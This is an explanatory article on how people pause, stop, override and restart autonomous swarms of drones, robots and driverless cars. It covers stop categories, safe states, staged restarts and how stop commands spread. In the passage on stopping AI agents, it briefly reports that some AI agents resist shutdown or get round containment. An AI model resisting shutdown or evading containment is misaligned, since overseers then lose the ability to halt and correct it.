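# Human oversight of autonomous swarms: how to pause, stop, override and resume machines that act on their own

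## What a swarm is, and why one switch does not stop it

Human oversight of autonomous swarms means that one person or a few people supervise groups of machines or programs that coordinate largely among themselves. The members may be ground robots, drones, driverless vehicles or software agents. Oversight includes directing the group, for example by setting it a task, as well as pausing it, stopping it, overruling part of it and letting it resume. For a single machine, an off switch provides most of this control. A swarm often has no single place for such a switch, and its members respond to one another as well as to the person in charge.

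The subject has roots in computer animation, where programmers in the 1980s learned to simulate flocks of birds, and in robotics, where engineers built groups of simple machines on similar principles. Kolling, Walker and colleagues describe their 2015 paper, *Human Interaction with Robot Swarms*, as the first survey of how people and swarms work together. At the time, most robot swarms were still in laboratories and simulations. The survey gives three reasons for involving a person. A person can spot where the automation falls short, may have information that never reaches the machines, and can tell them when the goal has changed. Any of these can also be a reason to interrupt the swarm.

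### Units, swarms and fleets

A swarm is a group of robots, drones, vehicles or software agents that coordinate largely among themselves, by local rules or messages, under few supervisors. Each member is a unit. The conductor is the person who supervises the whole swarm and may command it. Many swarms also have an orchestrator, which is software that assigns work to the units and relays the conductor's commands.

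In one example, 1,000 small drones search a flooded valley for stranded people. One conductor sits at a ground station. An orchestrator on her computer divides the valley into search areas and relays her commands, while the drones coordinate their spacing and routes over short-range radio.

If each drone searches its own strip and ignores the others, the drones are a fleet of independent machines rather than a swarm. The two differ in how much work they make for the operator, which Kolling and colleagues describe with notation from computer science. If n machines work independently and each needs the same attention, the operator's effort is O(n), meaning that it grows in proportion to n, so twice as many drones take twice the work. If the machines handle their own coordination, one action, such as drawing a search region on a map, can command any number of them. The effort is then O(1), meaning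 that it does not depend on n. In the worst case, the machines depend on one another but leave the coordination to the operator, as when several robots push one box, and the effort grows faster than n.

Ideally, the operator's effort is O(1), meaning it stays the same however many robots are in the swarm. If the operator has to divide the swarm or command its parts separately, the effort rises towards O(n), in proportion to the number of robots, and may exceed it. Interruptions often require this. For example, an operator may need to move forty drones out of a helicopter's path while the other 960 keep searching.

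People disagree about which groups of robots count as swarms. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli (2020), in *Swarm Robotics*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, require the robots to coordinate their actions towards a common goal. Intel's light show at the 2018 Winter Olympics, with 1,218 drones, fails this test because an external computer commanded each drone. Bates and Quick (2025), in *Drones Aren’t Swarming Yet — But They Could*, use a stricter definition that also excludes groups that follow a leader drone and groups of a hundred drones under one operator. They report no evidence of a true drone swarm anywhere. Bates runs a start-up that licenses the kind of software they urge the Pentagon to buy, so she has a stake in the strict definition. The broader definition is more practical for oversight, because a hundred drones under one operator need a working stop command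 whether or not they count as a swarm.

### How three local rules make a flock

A swarm can behave as a group without any unit storing that behaviour as a goal. Reynolds (1987), in *Flocks, Herds, and Schools*, gave the classic demonstration. He simulated birds, which he called boids, and programmed each with three rules, in falling order of priority:

- Keep apart: avoid collisions with nearby flockmates.
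- Align: match their velocity, meaning both speed and heading.
- Stay together: steer towards the centre of the nearby flockmates.

Each rule proposes an acceleration. In simplified form, if a boid has velocity v and its neighbours have average velocity V, the aligning rule pushes it in proportion to V − v. If it is at position x and its neighbours' average position is X, the rule for staying together pushes it in the direction X − x. The rule for keeping apart pushes it away from any neighbour that is too near. A boid's total acceleration is limited, so the program adds the proposed accelerations in order of priority until it reaches the limit. When a crash is imminent, avoidance can use all the available acceleration, and the boid briefly stops following the rule for staying together.

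The boids' behaviour depends on each one responding only to those nearby. In an earlier version, every boid steered for the centre of the entire flock, and widely scattered boids all converged on one point at once. With only a local view, the boids form a flock, turn together and split around obstacles. An onlooker still gets what Reynolds calls a "strong impression of intentional, centralized control". If the 1,000 drones fly by these rules, the conductor has no "flock" setting to switch off.

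Reynolds also had to get his flocks to go where the film needed them, so he gave them a shared target, either a direction or a point in space, which the animation script copied into every boid's memory. Each boid then added a pull towards the target to its other behaviours. This is an early example of a person commanding a swarm without steering each member individually. Air University's *Designing for Doctrine Decentralized Execution in Unmanned Swarms* uses Reynolds's three behaviours as a model for military drones. *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* (2026) deals with "ungovernable" swarms, such as wild flocks and schools of fish, whose members cannot receive even a shared target. It simulates them with Reynolds's rules and adds a repulsion from a robot helper, so that a person can herd the group by directing the helper.

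### Where a human command can enter

Scharre (2015), in *Commanding the Swarm*, distinguishes four ways of coordinating a group: central control, hierarchy, agreement among the units, and emergent coordination.

Under central control, units report to one planner, which assigns each of them a task. The human operator sends commands to the planner. This arrangement takes a lot of bandwidth, and the planner is a weak point, so designers can arrange for another unit to take over if it fails. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli give the example of a failing control drone that hands over to the drone with the lowest tail number, or to the one flying highest. The handover is meant to keep the mission going, but it also means that switching off the controller does not stop the swarm.

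In a hierarchy, the command goes to squad leaders, which pass it to their squads. With twenty squads of fifty drones, the conductor's station contacts twenty leaders instead of 1,000 drones. But a leader that misses a stop command may leave its whole squad flying, and the time a command takes to reach every drone increases with the size of the group.

Units can also coordinate by agreement, voting on a plan or bidding for tasks. This needs less bandwidth, although it may take several rounds to reach a good answer. The conductor can broadcast a command to all units at once or change the goal they bid on. If she stops a few drones, the rest may bid for the search areas those drones leave, which is useful after a breakdown but a problem if she wanted those areas left alone.

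Emergent coordination needs no direct messages. Units react to what their neighbours do, like Reynolds's boids, or to changes others have made in the environment, like termites when they build. Scharre points out that an opponent cannot cripple or hijack the whole swarm at once, because there is no central controller to attack. A human operator has no central controller to command either, so her command has to reach the units through something they already carry or sense.

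Kolling and colleagues describe four kinds of input to a swarm. The operator can switch the units to another stored behaviour, change a parameter such as their spacing, alter the environment (often virtually, with a simulated beacon), or steer a few leaders whose influence spreads to the rest. A beacon stays in place, so a drone that arrives late still encounters it, whereas a broadcast acts on units when they receive it. But in one foraging experiment, untrained operators did better by selecting behaviours than by placing beacons.

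No control architecture is best at everything. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli compared architectures on resilience, predictability, speed, sophistication and the operator's ability to intervene. They ranked the more sophisticated, decentralised ones as more resilient and harder to influence during a mission. These rankings are relative judgements that nobody has measured, but the pattern is plausible, because a swarm that carries on when units drop out will also carry on when an operator switches some of them off.

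### Four commands

Everyday speech uses "stop" for several commands that leave a drone in quite different conditions.

- A stop ends a unit's activity until someone deliberately restarts it. A stopped search drone lands and stays down.
- A pause suspends activity while keeping the task and its state. A paused drone hovers, and it keeps its search area and the record of what it has already covered.
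- An override replaces a unit's own choice with the conductor's while the unit keeps running. The drone's software has picked the east bank, and the conductor sends it west.
- To resume is to let paused or stopped units act again.

None of these need mean cutting the power. A drone with dead motors falls.

### In the loop and on the loop

With a human in the loop, the system proposes an act and waits until a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and may intervene. The difference is greatest when the person sends no instruction, for example because the radio link has failed. A drone waiting for approval then does not perform the act, but a drone with a human on the loop carries on unless its designers have programmed it to do something else.

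Ekelhof and Persi Paoli describe CODE, a programme of the US military research agency DARPA in which a group of unmanned vehicles recommended actions and a human supervisor approved them, refused them or told the group to collect more data. This kind of approval gets slower as the group grows. If each of 1,000 drones needed one approval and each approval took five seconds, one round would take about 83 minutes. Kolling and colleagues therefore place human-swarm systems at 7 or above on Sheridan's ten-point scale of automation, on which 10 is full machine autonomy.

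Designers can use both positions in one system. Scharre suggests dividing the work among several people, with one watching the vehicles' health, another setting goals and another approving only high-risk acts such as the use of force. *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex scenarios* (2026) puts most of the human checks in planning. Operators can correct how the software labels the terrain, divides the mission and assigns the parts to robots. Software then monitors the execution, and the operator supervises without continuous low-level control.

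A person on the loop still has to judge when to step in. *HECTOR* (2026), a study of human supervision of robot fleets, treats this judgment as a central bottleneck and warns that falling back on manual remote control scales poorly with fleet size. Some swarms do better if the operator waits before giving the next command, a property researchers call neglect benevolence.

### Three senses of acting on one's own

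When people say that a drone "acted on its own", they may mean that it chose how to do an assigned task. Swarms are designed to do this. *Collaboration in Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) describes the usual division of labour, in which the human specifies an outcome and the robots' controllers translate it into actions that depend on one another. This changed how the US Air Force planned its test of Perdix, a swarm of 103 small drones released from military aircraft. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli report that the planners were used to having a flight plan for every aircraft. Because the Perdix drones worked out their paths in the air, the planners had to think of a "box" within which the drones could fly as they liked.

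A drone may also start a task that nobody assigned. For example, it might detect a drifting boat and leave its search area to follow it. The conductor might welcome this, or she might prefer that the drone keep searching.

The most serious sense is acting outside what anyone authorised, as when a drone leaves the box or drops a load it had permission only to carry. Who set the task is a separate question. Following the boat may be within the drone's permissions, while a drone on its assigned search can exceed them by cutting across closed airspace. A conductor who overrode every choice of route would lose the benefit of a swarm. When a drone has started a task itself, someone needs to decide whether it should continue. A drone that exceeds its permissions should be interrupted even if it was doing something useful.

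### Stopping 1,000 drones

Suppose the conductor presses stop. With one drone, she could look up and see whether it had landed. With 1,000, the state of the group is spread over 1,000 memories and the messages travelling between them, and her screen may show only a summary. A summary can be enough for steering. In an experiment that Kolling and colleagues report, operators who received only the swarm's estimated centre and average orientation performed about as well as those who received every robot's position. But an average is a poor guide when she needs to know whether any drones are still flying, because it may hardly change if twelve of them fly on.

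The command may also miss some units. According to the same survey, swarms tend to have less bandwidth, longer delays and poorer synchronisation than other robot systems, and can split into groups that have lost contact with one another. Even if each drone has a 99.9 per cent chance of receiving a message, independently of the others, all 1,000 receive it only 37 per cent of the time.

The neighbours then react. Suppose a drone following Reynolds's rules is flying at 10 metres per second, with seven neighbours at the same velocity. If one neighbour halts, the average velocity of the seven drops to about 8.6 metres per second, so the aligning rule now slows the drone down. The rule for staying together pulls it back towards the halted machine, and drones coming up from behind have to swerve. Their own neighbours respond in turn. Changes of direction spread through real flocks in much the same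 way. Reynolds notes that a turn starts with a single bird and crosses the flock like a shock wave. How far a halt would spread through a particular drone swarm depends on its settings and needs testing. Designers could make drones leave halted neighbours out of the average, but the drones would still have to fly around them.

By this time, some of the drones' actions have had effects outside the swarm. One drone has dropped a life raft. Another has mistakenly reported a sighting, and a boat crew is on its way to an empty roof. Landing all 1,000 drones does not turn the boat around, so someone has to radio the crew.

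## Stopping, pausing and resuming: the state each unit is left in

Whether a stop helps depends on the state it leaves each unit in. If the conductor lands her 1,000 search drones on a dry field, they are no longer a danger to anyone. If she lands them on floodwater, she loses them, and if she cuts their motors in the air, they may fall on the people they were searching for. A unit's safe state is the condition a stop must leave it in to cause no new harm, and it differs for a warehouse robot, a drone and a car.

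### Three ways to stop a machine

Factory engineers distinguish three ways to stop a machine, which they take from IEC 60204-1, an international standard on the electrical equipment of machines. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories*, a page from a robot manufacturer's manual, lists them:

- Category 0: cut the power at once.
- Category 1: brake in a controlled way under power, then cut the power once the machine stands still.
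- Category 2: brake in a controlled way and keep the power on.

A category 0 stop depends least on working software, since opening a switch is enough, but it gives up control over the movement. Every joint of a robot arm brakes as fast as it can, and the arm may leave its programmed path, according to Universal Robots' *Glossary*. In a category 1 stop, the arm stays on its path while it slows down. Some machines coast after losing power, and the drive manufacturer Schneider Electric warns operators to keep out of the area until the machine stops. A category 0 stop can also slow the restart, because the machine must be reset to its initial state, according to the trade magazine Control Design.

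The red emergency button on a Universal Robots arm triggers a category 1 stop. A light curtain or scanner that detects a person coming close typically triggers a category 2 stop, in which the arm stands still under power while the controller monitors it. An emergency stop has to end with the power off, because a fault in a live drive could set the machine moving again.

A category 2 stop resembles a pause, but the stop categories cover only motion and power, not what happens to the task. *Hector UI* (Fabian and von Stryk, 2023) describes an operator's screen for rescue robots with separate controls for "Pause / Resume" and "Stop mission", which resets the mission's state. Either command may leave the robot standing in the same spot with its motors powered, but the robot can resume its task list where it left off only after a pause.

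The IEC standard *Safety of machinery* (2016) covers machines that nobody carries by hand while they work, including coordinated groups of machines. A warehouse full of robots fits this description. Other rules govern drones and cars, but the three categories are still useful for comparing them.

| | Category 0 | Category 1 | Category 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse robot | Halts within a short distance and stays put | Halts on its path, then switches off | Halts, ready to move again |
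| Multirotor drone | Falls | Lands, then stops its motors | Hovers until its battery runs low |
| Driverless car | Rolls on, unless its brakes engage by themselves | Brakes or pulls over, then switches off | Waits with its brakes on, ready to drive |

For the warehouse robot, cutting the power is usually safe. A machine moving at speed v and slowing at a constant rate a travels v²/2a before it halts. A robot moving at 2 metres per second and slowing by 2 metres per second every second therefore stops within 1 metre. Designers can fit brakes that a spring closes and an electric current holds open, so that a loss of power applies them. The floor holds the robot up with or without power. A robot that grips its load with an electromagnet is an exception, because it would drop the load. *Safety of machinery* (ISO 13850, 2015), the international standard for emergency stops, notes that auxiliary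 equipment such as magnetic chucks may have to keep running.

A car needs power to stop quickly and in a safe place. At 50 kilometres per hour (13.9 metres per second), a car braking at 7 metres per second squared stops in about 14 metres. If it only loses drive, and friction and air resistance slow it at 0.2 metres per second squared, it rolls for nearly 500 metres. In a driverless car, the steering computer may be off too. Even a car that brakes perfectly can stop on a level crossing or in front of a fire station, so the definition of its safe state must include where it stops.

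A multirotor drone stays up only because its propellers push air downwards. If its power is cut at a height of 50 metres, it falls uncontrolled for about 3.2 seconds and hits the ground at roughly 110 kilometres per hour, ignoring air resistance.

### What a drone can do instead of falling

A drone that receives a stop or a pause can hover, land where it is, return to its launch point, or terminate the flight.

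Hovering is a suitable way for a drone to pause, but it drains the battery, so every pause has a time limit. If a drone has 15 minutes of flight left, needs 6 to get home and keeps 3 in reserve, it can hover for 15 − 6 − 3 = 6 minutes. These limits differ across a swarm, so during a long pause the drones leave one by one and fly home past those still hovering.

Landing from 50 metres takes about 25 seconds at a descent of 2 metres per second, and afterwards the drone needs no power to stay where it is. Landing on the spot is a good default over a sports field but a poor one over a motorway, a crowd or a flooded valley, where the drone needs either a map of safe landing places or a camera that can find one.

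Returning to the launch field takes a drone to a place that somebody has already checked, but keeps it flying for minutes after the command. It works badly when the whole swarm returns at once. If the field can take one landing every two seconds, 1,000 drones need more than half an hour to land, which is longer than many small drones can fly. A conductor who wants them all on the ground quickly has to send some elsewhere.

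Terminating a flight means deliberately ending it by cutting the motors and sometimes releasing a parachute. This makes sense when a drone no longer responds properly and would be more dangerous if it kept flying than if it came down where it is, for example when it is about to leave an empty test range and enter an airport's approach path.

No single choice works for every drone in the swarm. One with a faulty position sensor cannot find its way home, and one over water should not land. Designers therefore need an ordered list of options for each unit, and the same list can be used if the radio link fails. ISO 13850 makes this the designer's job by requiring an emergency stop that a person can trigger without first considering the effects. The stop must also halt dangerous movement without creating additional hazards or needing further intervention. This is demanding for a swarm, because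 when the conductor presses one button, the software has to choose a suitable option for each of 1,000 drones. The standard exempts machines on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk, and a drone whose only stop was a motor cut-off would often fit that exemption.

### When an abrupt stop does the damage

*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how to interrupt AI systems, distinguishes four kinds of stop. The typical cases are escalators, process plants, railways and AI agents.

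On an escalator the danger is visible, anyone may press the emergency stop button, and pressing it is generally safe, though the sudden stop can throw riders off balance. For ordinary halts, Washington's transit authority used a "glide stop", which brought the steps to rest within 60 inches (about 1.5 metres). Hesitating to press the button can do far more harm. A man who became caught in an escalator at a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, in February 2026 died ten days later. Riders had passed him for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the escalator.

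Stopping a chemical plant abruptly can cause an accident. The running process keeps heat, pressure and reactive material under control. Cutting the power or closing a valve at the wrong moment can lead to a runaway reaction or a gas release. Engineers therefore plan the order of the shutdown in advance. When a reading crosses a threshold, sensors and automatic valves bring the plant to a defined safe state, and the system is often designed so that a loss of power or signal has the same effect. A flying drone poses a similar problem on a smaller scale, because it has to land before its motors can safely stop.

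A train can usually brake without harm to itself, but it then stands in the path of the next one. Under the Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rule book, the guard of a stopped train had to go at least three-quarters of a mile back down the line, unless he reached a signal box sooner, to lay small explosive charges on the rail. A following driver who set one off had to stop. Stopping can also strand passengers between stations, so on modern British trains the passenger alarm applies the brakes automatically only at a platform. Between stations the train keeps going, and the driver decides whether to stop there or continue to the next platform.

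People also react to a stop that seems to have no effect. At Holland Park station in London in 2013, passengers in a smoke-filled train pulled the alarm, saw no response and could not open the doors. About thirteen of them, including children, climbed out onto the track. The alarm had worked as intended, but nobody had told them. Passengers in a stalled driverless taxi could be in a similar position, so a good stop includes a message to whoever is inside or nearby.

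AI agents' activity runs across models, tools, cloud services and users, so halting it at one point may leave it running at another. Instructions already sent and tasks already scheduled remain after the halt. Researchers have also found that some AI agents resist shutdown or get round containment.

Perez does not simply rank the four, because the plant and the railway are difficult in different ways. A drone swarm has both difficulties, since each drone needs its own orderly shutdown and each halted drone becomes an obstacle to its neighbours. The boat crew on its way to an empty roof adds the problem of AI agents, because a message has left the swarm and no shutdown sequence inside a drone can recall it.

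Perez also examined how often anyone stops a harmful AI system. Two language models independently coded some 1,400 incidents from a public database. No stop occurred in roughly 80 per cent of the 1,213 incidents that Perez kept. When a stop was possible but did not happen in incidents involving vehicles and robots, what was missing was mostly the technical capacity to stop. The 80 per cent is not a failure rate for stops in general, because a database of harm will contain few cases in which a timely stop prevented the harm.

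Machines can also leave a safe state some time after they enter it. In July 2013 a freight train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil stood overnight on a slope at Nantes, Quebec, above the town of Lac-Mégantic. The engineer had applied too few hand brakes to hold it, so it also depended on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive to keep up their pressure. When that locomotive caught fire, the firefighters sensibly shut off its fuel and electrical breakers, as railway instructions directed. With the locomotive off, the air pressure leaked away and the train rolled into the town, where 47 people died. A hovering drone also needs power to stay in place, but a drone on level ground stays put even with a flat battery.

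### The San Francisco standstill

On 20 December 2025, a power failure knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco, and Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the streets. Fortune (2025) described videos of several cars standing in the middle of the road with their hazard lights flashing. These were in effect category 2 stops, since the cars still had power and were ready to drive, but they had stopped in the wrong place.

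Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) gives the company's explanation. Its software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but occasionally a car requests a confirmation check before it proceeds. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, and a spike in requests created a backlog. Some cars added to the congestion while they waited for a reply. Waymo had introduced the checks out of caution when its service was young, and they had worked in smaller outages.

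Some invented figures show how quickly this can happen. Suppose remote staff can answer 40 requests a minute. At 30 requests a minute, no car waits long. At 60, the queue grows by 20 a minute, so after a quarter of an hour 300 cars are waiting and a new request takes seven and a half minutes to reach the front. It is reasonable for each car to wait when its software is uncertain, but when the same event causes hundreds of cars to do so at once, they all wait for the same people. By the definition used earlier, Waymo's cars are closer to a fleet of independent machines than to a swarm, but sharing a queue was enough to make each car's wait depend on the others.

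Waymo then paused the service in the area. It directed the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots "in waves". Unlike a car waiting at a junction, a parked car leaves room for a fire engine.

Waymo announced a software update for the whole fleet that tells the cars about regional power cuts so that they cross dark junctions more decisively. Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) also reported the plan. The update should reduce the number of requests in the next power cut, but it helps less with other events that could confuse many cars at once, such as a flood or a badly drawn map. Cars that make fewer requests also rely more on their own decisions at the junction. The severity of the standstill is hard to judge because Waymo's statement counts the 7,000 signals that cars crossed successfully but gives no number of stalled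 cars and no waiting times.

Aviation has a longer record of halting whole fleets. In March 2019, after two crashes, the US Federal Aviation Administration immediately grounded the Boeing 737 MAX but let aircraft already in the air continue to their soonest planned landing, as Perez recounts. Regulators have also changed how a fleet behaves without taking it out of service. In 2023, a US recall of two million Teslas added driver monitoring and restrictions through a software update.

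### Releasing the button must not restart the machine

Suppose a worker presses the emergency stop because a colleague has climbed into a machine, and someone else later pulls the button back out. If that restarted the machine, the colleague could die.

ISO 13850 therefore separates releasing the stop from starting the machine. The stop stays in force until a person deliberately resets it by releasing the device that triggered it, and until then no start command may take effect on the operations it has halted. Under the standard, the reset "shall not initiate machine start up". It only permits a start, and someone must then give a separate start command. A guide from NIST, the US standards agency, records the same principle in older European machinery rules.

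The standard also requires a machine's instructions to tell users to look for the reason for the stop before they release the device, according to a clause quoted by IDEC, which makes emergency stop switches. Where several people work inside a danger zone, IDEC advises each worker to put a personal padlock on the pressed switch and keep the key, so nobody can release it until the last worker has come out.

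A pause can follow looser rules. When a light curtain halts an arm from Universal Robots, the arm may resume automatically or need a manual reset, depending on how the installer set it up. Automatic resumption is reasonable if the sensors can confirm that the person has left, but it is a bad idea after a collision.

Radio and software make the separation harder to maintain. A start command sent during the stop may sit in a queue and reach a drone just after the reset, so the drone has to discard such commands instead of storing them. Fabian and von Stryk advise operators to use the on-screen emergency stop only in non-critical situations, because it relies on ordinary network transmission. The robots also have hardware stops, which act independently and report their state to the same software. The screen shows whether any stop is active and can expand to show each one, which helps an operator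 who is about to restart.

### Restarting a group

Restarting one machine takes a reset and a start command. In a group, the units also have to agree with one another again, and their surroundings may have changed while they were stopped. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) sorts 361 requirements from standards, regulations and research papers, and its example of human control includes a person who authorises restarts after failures. In a swarm, that person has to check several things before authorising a restart.

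Suppose two search drones collide over the river and the conductor lands the whole swarm. Forty minutes later she wants to continue.

She first asks why the two drones collided. If a gust caught them, the other 998 are probably fine. If both had a faulty height reading after the morning's software update, every drone that received the update is suspect. She may not need a complete explanation. Perez points out that when US regulators grounded the Boeing 787 in 2013 and the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019, they required specified repairs to each aircraft before it flew again. They didn't set a return date or wait for the accident investigations to finish.

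Next she counts the units. Of the 1,000 drones, 994 report that they are on the ground, two have crashed, and four are silent. A silent drone may be sitting in a tree or still flying with a broken radio, so she needs a list of individual drones rather than a summary. She also needs to know where her ground crew is. Someone may be changing a battery with a hand next to a propeller, and a software version of IDEC's padlock would let that person block that drone until the work is done.

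The safest next step is to cancel every unfinished task and issue new ones. Before the stop, for example, one drone had orders to drop a raft beside a roof. A helicopter has since picked up the family there, and the raft could now hit a rescuer. The orchestrator can number each restart and attach that number to every command, and the drones then ignore any command with an older number. The drones should keep their record of the ground they have searched, since it is still true, although a report that a roof is empty becomes less reliable with time.

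The drones then have to agree on positions and roles. Crew members may have moved some of them, so each drone needs a fresh position reading before it works out its distance from the others. If a squad chose a new leader while the old one was silent, the squad may split between the two when the old leader comes back. The restart number also helps prevent this, because the drones accept only a leader appointed under the latest number.

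She now starts a few drones, watches them, and then releases more. The rarer a fault is, the more drones she needs in the first group to detect it. If a fault affects a share p of the drones, it will appear at least once in a randomly chosen test group of n with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a fault in one drone out of a hundred, that probability is less than 10 per cent with a group of 10 and about 40 per cent with a group of 50. It takes about 300 drones to reach 95 per cent. A small first group is therefore good for catching faults that most of the drones share, such as a bad update, but it will often miss rare faults and cannot reveal problems that appear only in a crowd. She therefore has reason to release the drones in several waves of increasing size, checking after each one and being ready to stop again.

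Restarting every unit at once can recreate the problem that caused the stop. In the invented robotaxi example, staff can answer 40 requests a minute. If 600 parked cars set off together while the traffic lights are still dark, and each sends one request in the first minute, cars will stand at junctions for up to about 15 minutes waiting for a reply. If the operator instead releases 40 cars a minute, the last car also leaves after about 15 minutes, but the cars wait at the kerb.

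Warehouse robots can block one another in a different way. Robot A has stopped in an aisle with a saved route into the junction, where robot B has stopped with a saved route into the aisle. Before the stop, traffic software would have made A back up to let B through. If both resume their saved routes at once, they meet head-on, their sensors halt them, and each waits for the other while a queue builds behind them. Starting B alone would not help while A blocks the aisle. The software has to replan the routes from the robots' current positions, then release the robots in an order that clears the junctions first.

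Staged returns also occur outside robotics. In June 2026 the AI company Anthropic withdrew two models after a US government directive. According to Perez, the government had cited a method of bypassing safeguards, and Anthropic trained a filter to block it before restoring access in stages.

### European rules for autonomous mobile machinery

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. It adds requirements for autonomous mobile machinery, meaning mobile machines with a mode in which they travel and work safely without an operator's constant involvement. Warehouse and farm robots are typical examples. The Regulation excludes means of transport by air, and road vehicles that have their own approval rules, so it does not cover the search drones or the driverless taxis.

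Its general rule on starting is close to ISO's. A machine may start, or restart after a stop for any reason, only when someone deliberately operates a control meant for that purpose. However, a machine in automatic mode may restart on its own if this creates no danger. For machines that work together, the stop controls must also be able to halt connected equipment if its continued operation could be dangerous. In a warehouse, a conveyor that feeds a halted robot plainly counts as connected, but a robot three aisles away may not.

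Where an autonomous machine needs supervision, the Regulation requires a dedicated supervisory function. This function must give a remote supervisor a complete and accurate view of the machine's operation, movement and safe positioning, and alert the supervisor to present or impending danger that requires intervention. The supervisor may use it only to stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and into a safe state. The function must allow these actions only when the supervisor can see the machine's travel and working area, directly or through cameras, and its protective devices are working. A supervisor therefore could not restart a group of 200 robots from a summary screen alone. The machine must be able to operate only when the supervisory function is active.

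## How a stop command reaches every unit

A drone starts landing when a stop message arrives or when an expected message fails to arrive. The conductor can broadcast the stop to all units at once, or the units can relay it to one another. Each unit can also hold a permission to act that lapses unless the conductor keeps renewing it. These methods differ in speed, reliability, and how much the conductor knows afterwards about which units have stopped.

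### Broadcasting to every unit

In a broadcast, the conductor presses stop, the orchestrator sends one radio message, and every unit that receives it begins its shutdown. Sending the message takes no longer for 1,000 units than for ten.

Suppose each of the 1,000 search drones misses any given message with probability 0.05. On average, 1,000 × 0.05 = 50 drones then miss a single broadcast. If the orchestrator sends the message three times and the misses are independent, the probability that a given drone misses all three copies and flies on is 0.05³ = 0.000125. An average of 0.125 drones then miss the command, and there is an 88 per cent chance that every drone receives it. Repeating a stop does no harm, because a drone that is already landing can ignore the later copies.

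This calculation is wrong when one cause blocks many messages together. Suppose the 5 per cent arises because a transmitter on the riverbank blocks the channel for 5 per cent of the time. A single broadcast still misses 50 drones on average, but it reaches all 1,000 drones 19 times out of 20 and none the other time. If each burst of interference lasts a minute and the orchestrator sends its three copies within a second, the copies nearly always succeed or fail together, so the average stays close to 50. Similarly, a single drone behind a hill will probably miss every copy.

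Spreading copies of the stop command over a longer time helps against short bursts of interference, but a drone flying at 10 metres per second travels 10 metres further for each second of delay. Sending copies on a second frequency band also helps if the drones carry a second receiver.

The conductor cannot tell from the broadcast alone which drones have stopped. She needs replies, and some of those get lost too. If 950 of 1,000 drones receive the command and 5 per cent of their replies are lost, about 902 replies arrive. Of the 98 or so silent drones, 50 never received the command and about 48 have obeyed it. She cannot tell which are which, so the orchestrator has to resend the command to every drone that has not answered. Replies also take up channel time. At 2 milliseconds each, 1,000 drones need 2 seconds to answer in turn, and if they all answer at once, their replies interfere with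 one another.

A reply may confirm only that the message arrived. The conductor also needs to know whether the drone has changed what it is doing and reached a safe state. In July 2023, a pilot launched 500 light-show drones over Victoria Harbour in Melbourne's Docklands, and 427 of them ended up in the water. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's investigation report, *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2* (RPA means remotely piloted aircraft), reconstructs the commands second by second. Many drones were already out of position when the pilot ordered the group to loiter, or hold position in the air. The first attempt failed because the pilot had not selected any aircraft to receive the command. Five seconds later the pilot tried again, and the command reached every drone still connected to the ground computer.

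But the wind was more than twice the drones' limit, and their motors could not produce enough lift to hold them in place. Most sank into the harbour. About a minute after the command, the computer had lost its connection to almost 400 drones, most of which had last appeared on the screen in loiter mode. The drones had accepted the command but were still coming down, so a conductor needs to see each drone's height and speed as well as its mode.

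These drones flew fixed paths and had no sensors for avoiding one another, so by the earlier definition they were a fleet rather than a swarm, but the problem of delivering a command to hundreds of aircraft is the same. A stop button that applies to the whole group unless the conductor narrows it would have saved the pilot five seconds. When a command failed to reach an aircraft, the ground software showed a pop-up warning that the pilot had to acknowledge before doing anything else. This makes the failure hard to overlook but delays the next command.

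### Passing the command from unit to unit

In a relay, the orchestrator only has to reach one drone. That drone passes the command to another, then both pass it on, and so on, in a process computer scientists call gossip.

Suppose that in each round, every drone with the command sends it to one other drone in a swarm of 1,000, chosen at random. At first, almost every message goes to a drone without the command, so the number of informed drones roughly doubles each round. Doubling from 1 to 1,000 takes log₂(1,000), or about 10 rounds. Towards the end, most messages go to drones that already have the command. When nearly all 1,000 drones are sending, the chance that all of them miss a particular uninformed drone is about (1 − 1/1,000)¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37 per cent. The number of uninformed drones therefore shrinks by a factor of about 2.7 each round, and this phase adds ln(1,000), or about 7 rounds.

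A stop command thus takes about log₂(n) + ln(n) rounds to reach all n drones, which is 17 rounds for 1,000 drones and only 23 for 10,000. If each round takes a fifth of a second, 17 rounds take 3.4 seconds. At 10 metres per second, the last drone flies 34 metres before the command reaches it.

Lost messages slow a relay but need not leave any drone out, as long as the others keep sending. If 5 per cent of messages go missing at random, the command takes about 18 rounds to spread instead of 17. No drone can detect when all the others have the command, so designers have to set a number of rounds with some margin. Five extra rounds cut the expected number of drones still without the command by a factor of more than 100.

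The formula assumes that any drone can contact any other. Search drones with short-range radios reach only their neighbours, so a command has to cross the valley in hops from drone to drone. If the drones fly in a grid of about 32 by 32 and each contacts only its four nearest neighbours, a command that enters at one corner needs 62 hops to reach the opposite corner. If the swarm has split into two groups that are out of range of each other, a command sent to one group does not reach the other.

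A drone that switches everything off when it lands can no longer relay the stop command, so a few early landings may isolate the drones behind them. The radio therefore has to stay on for a while after the motors stop, unless the conductor has also ordered radio silence.

At first the conductor knows only that the command has entered the swarm. To learn which drones have landed, she needs reports passed back through the swarm. Each drone can carry a list with one entry for every drone, mark its own entry once it has landed, and merge its list with the lists it receives. A running total would be unreliable, because two drones may count the same neighbour. For 1,000 drones the list takes up 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes, and the conductor can read it from any drone within range. Completing the list takes at least about as long as spreading the command did. A blank entry does not prove that a drone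 is still flying, since its report may be on the way.

### Permission that runs out

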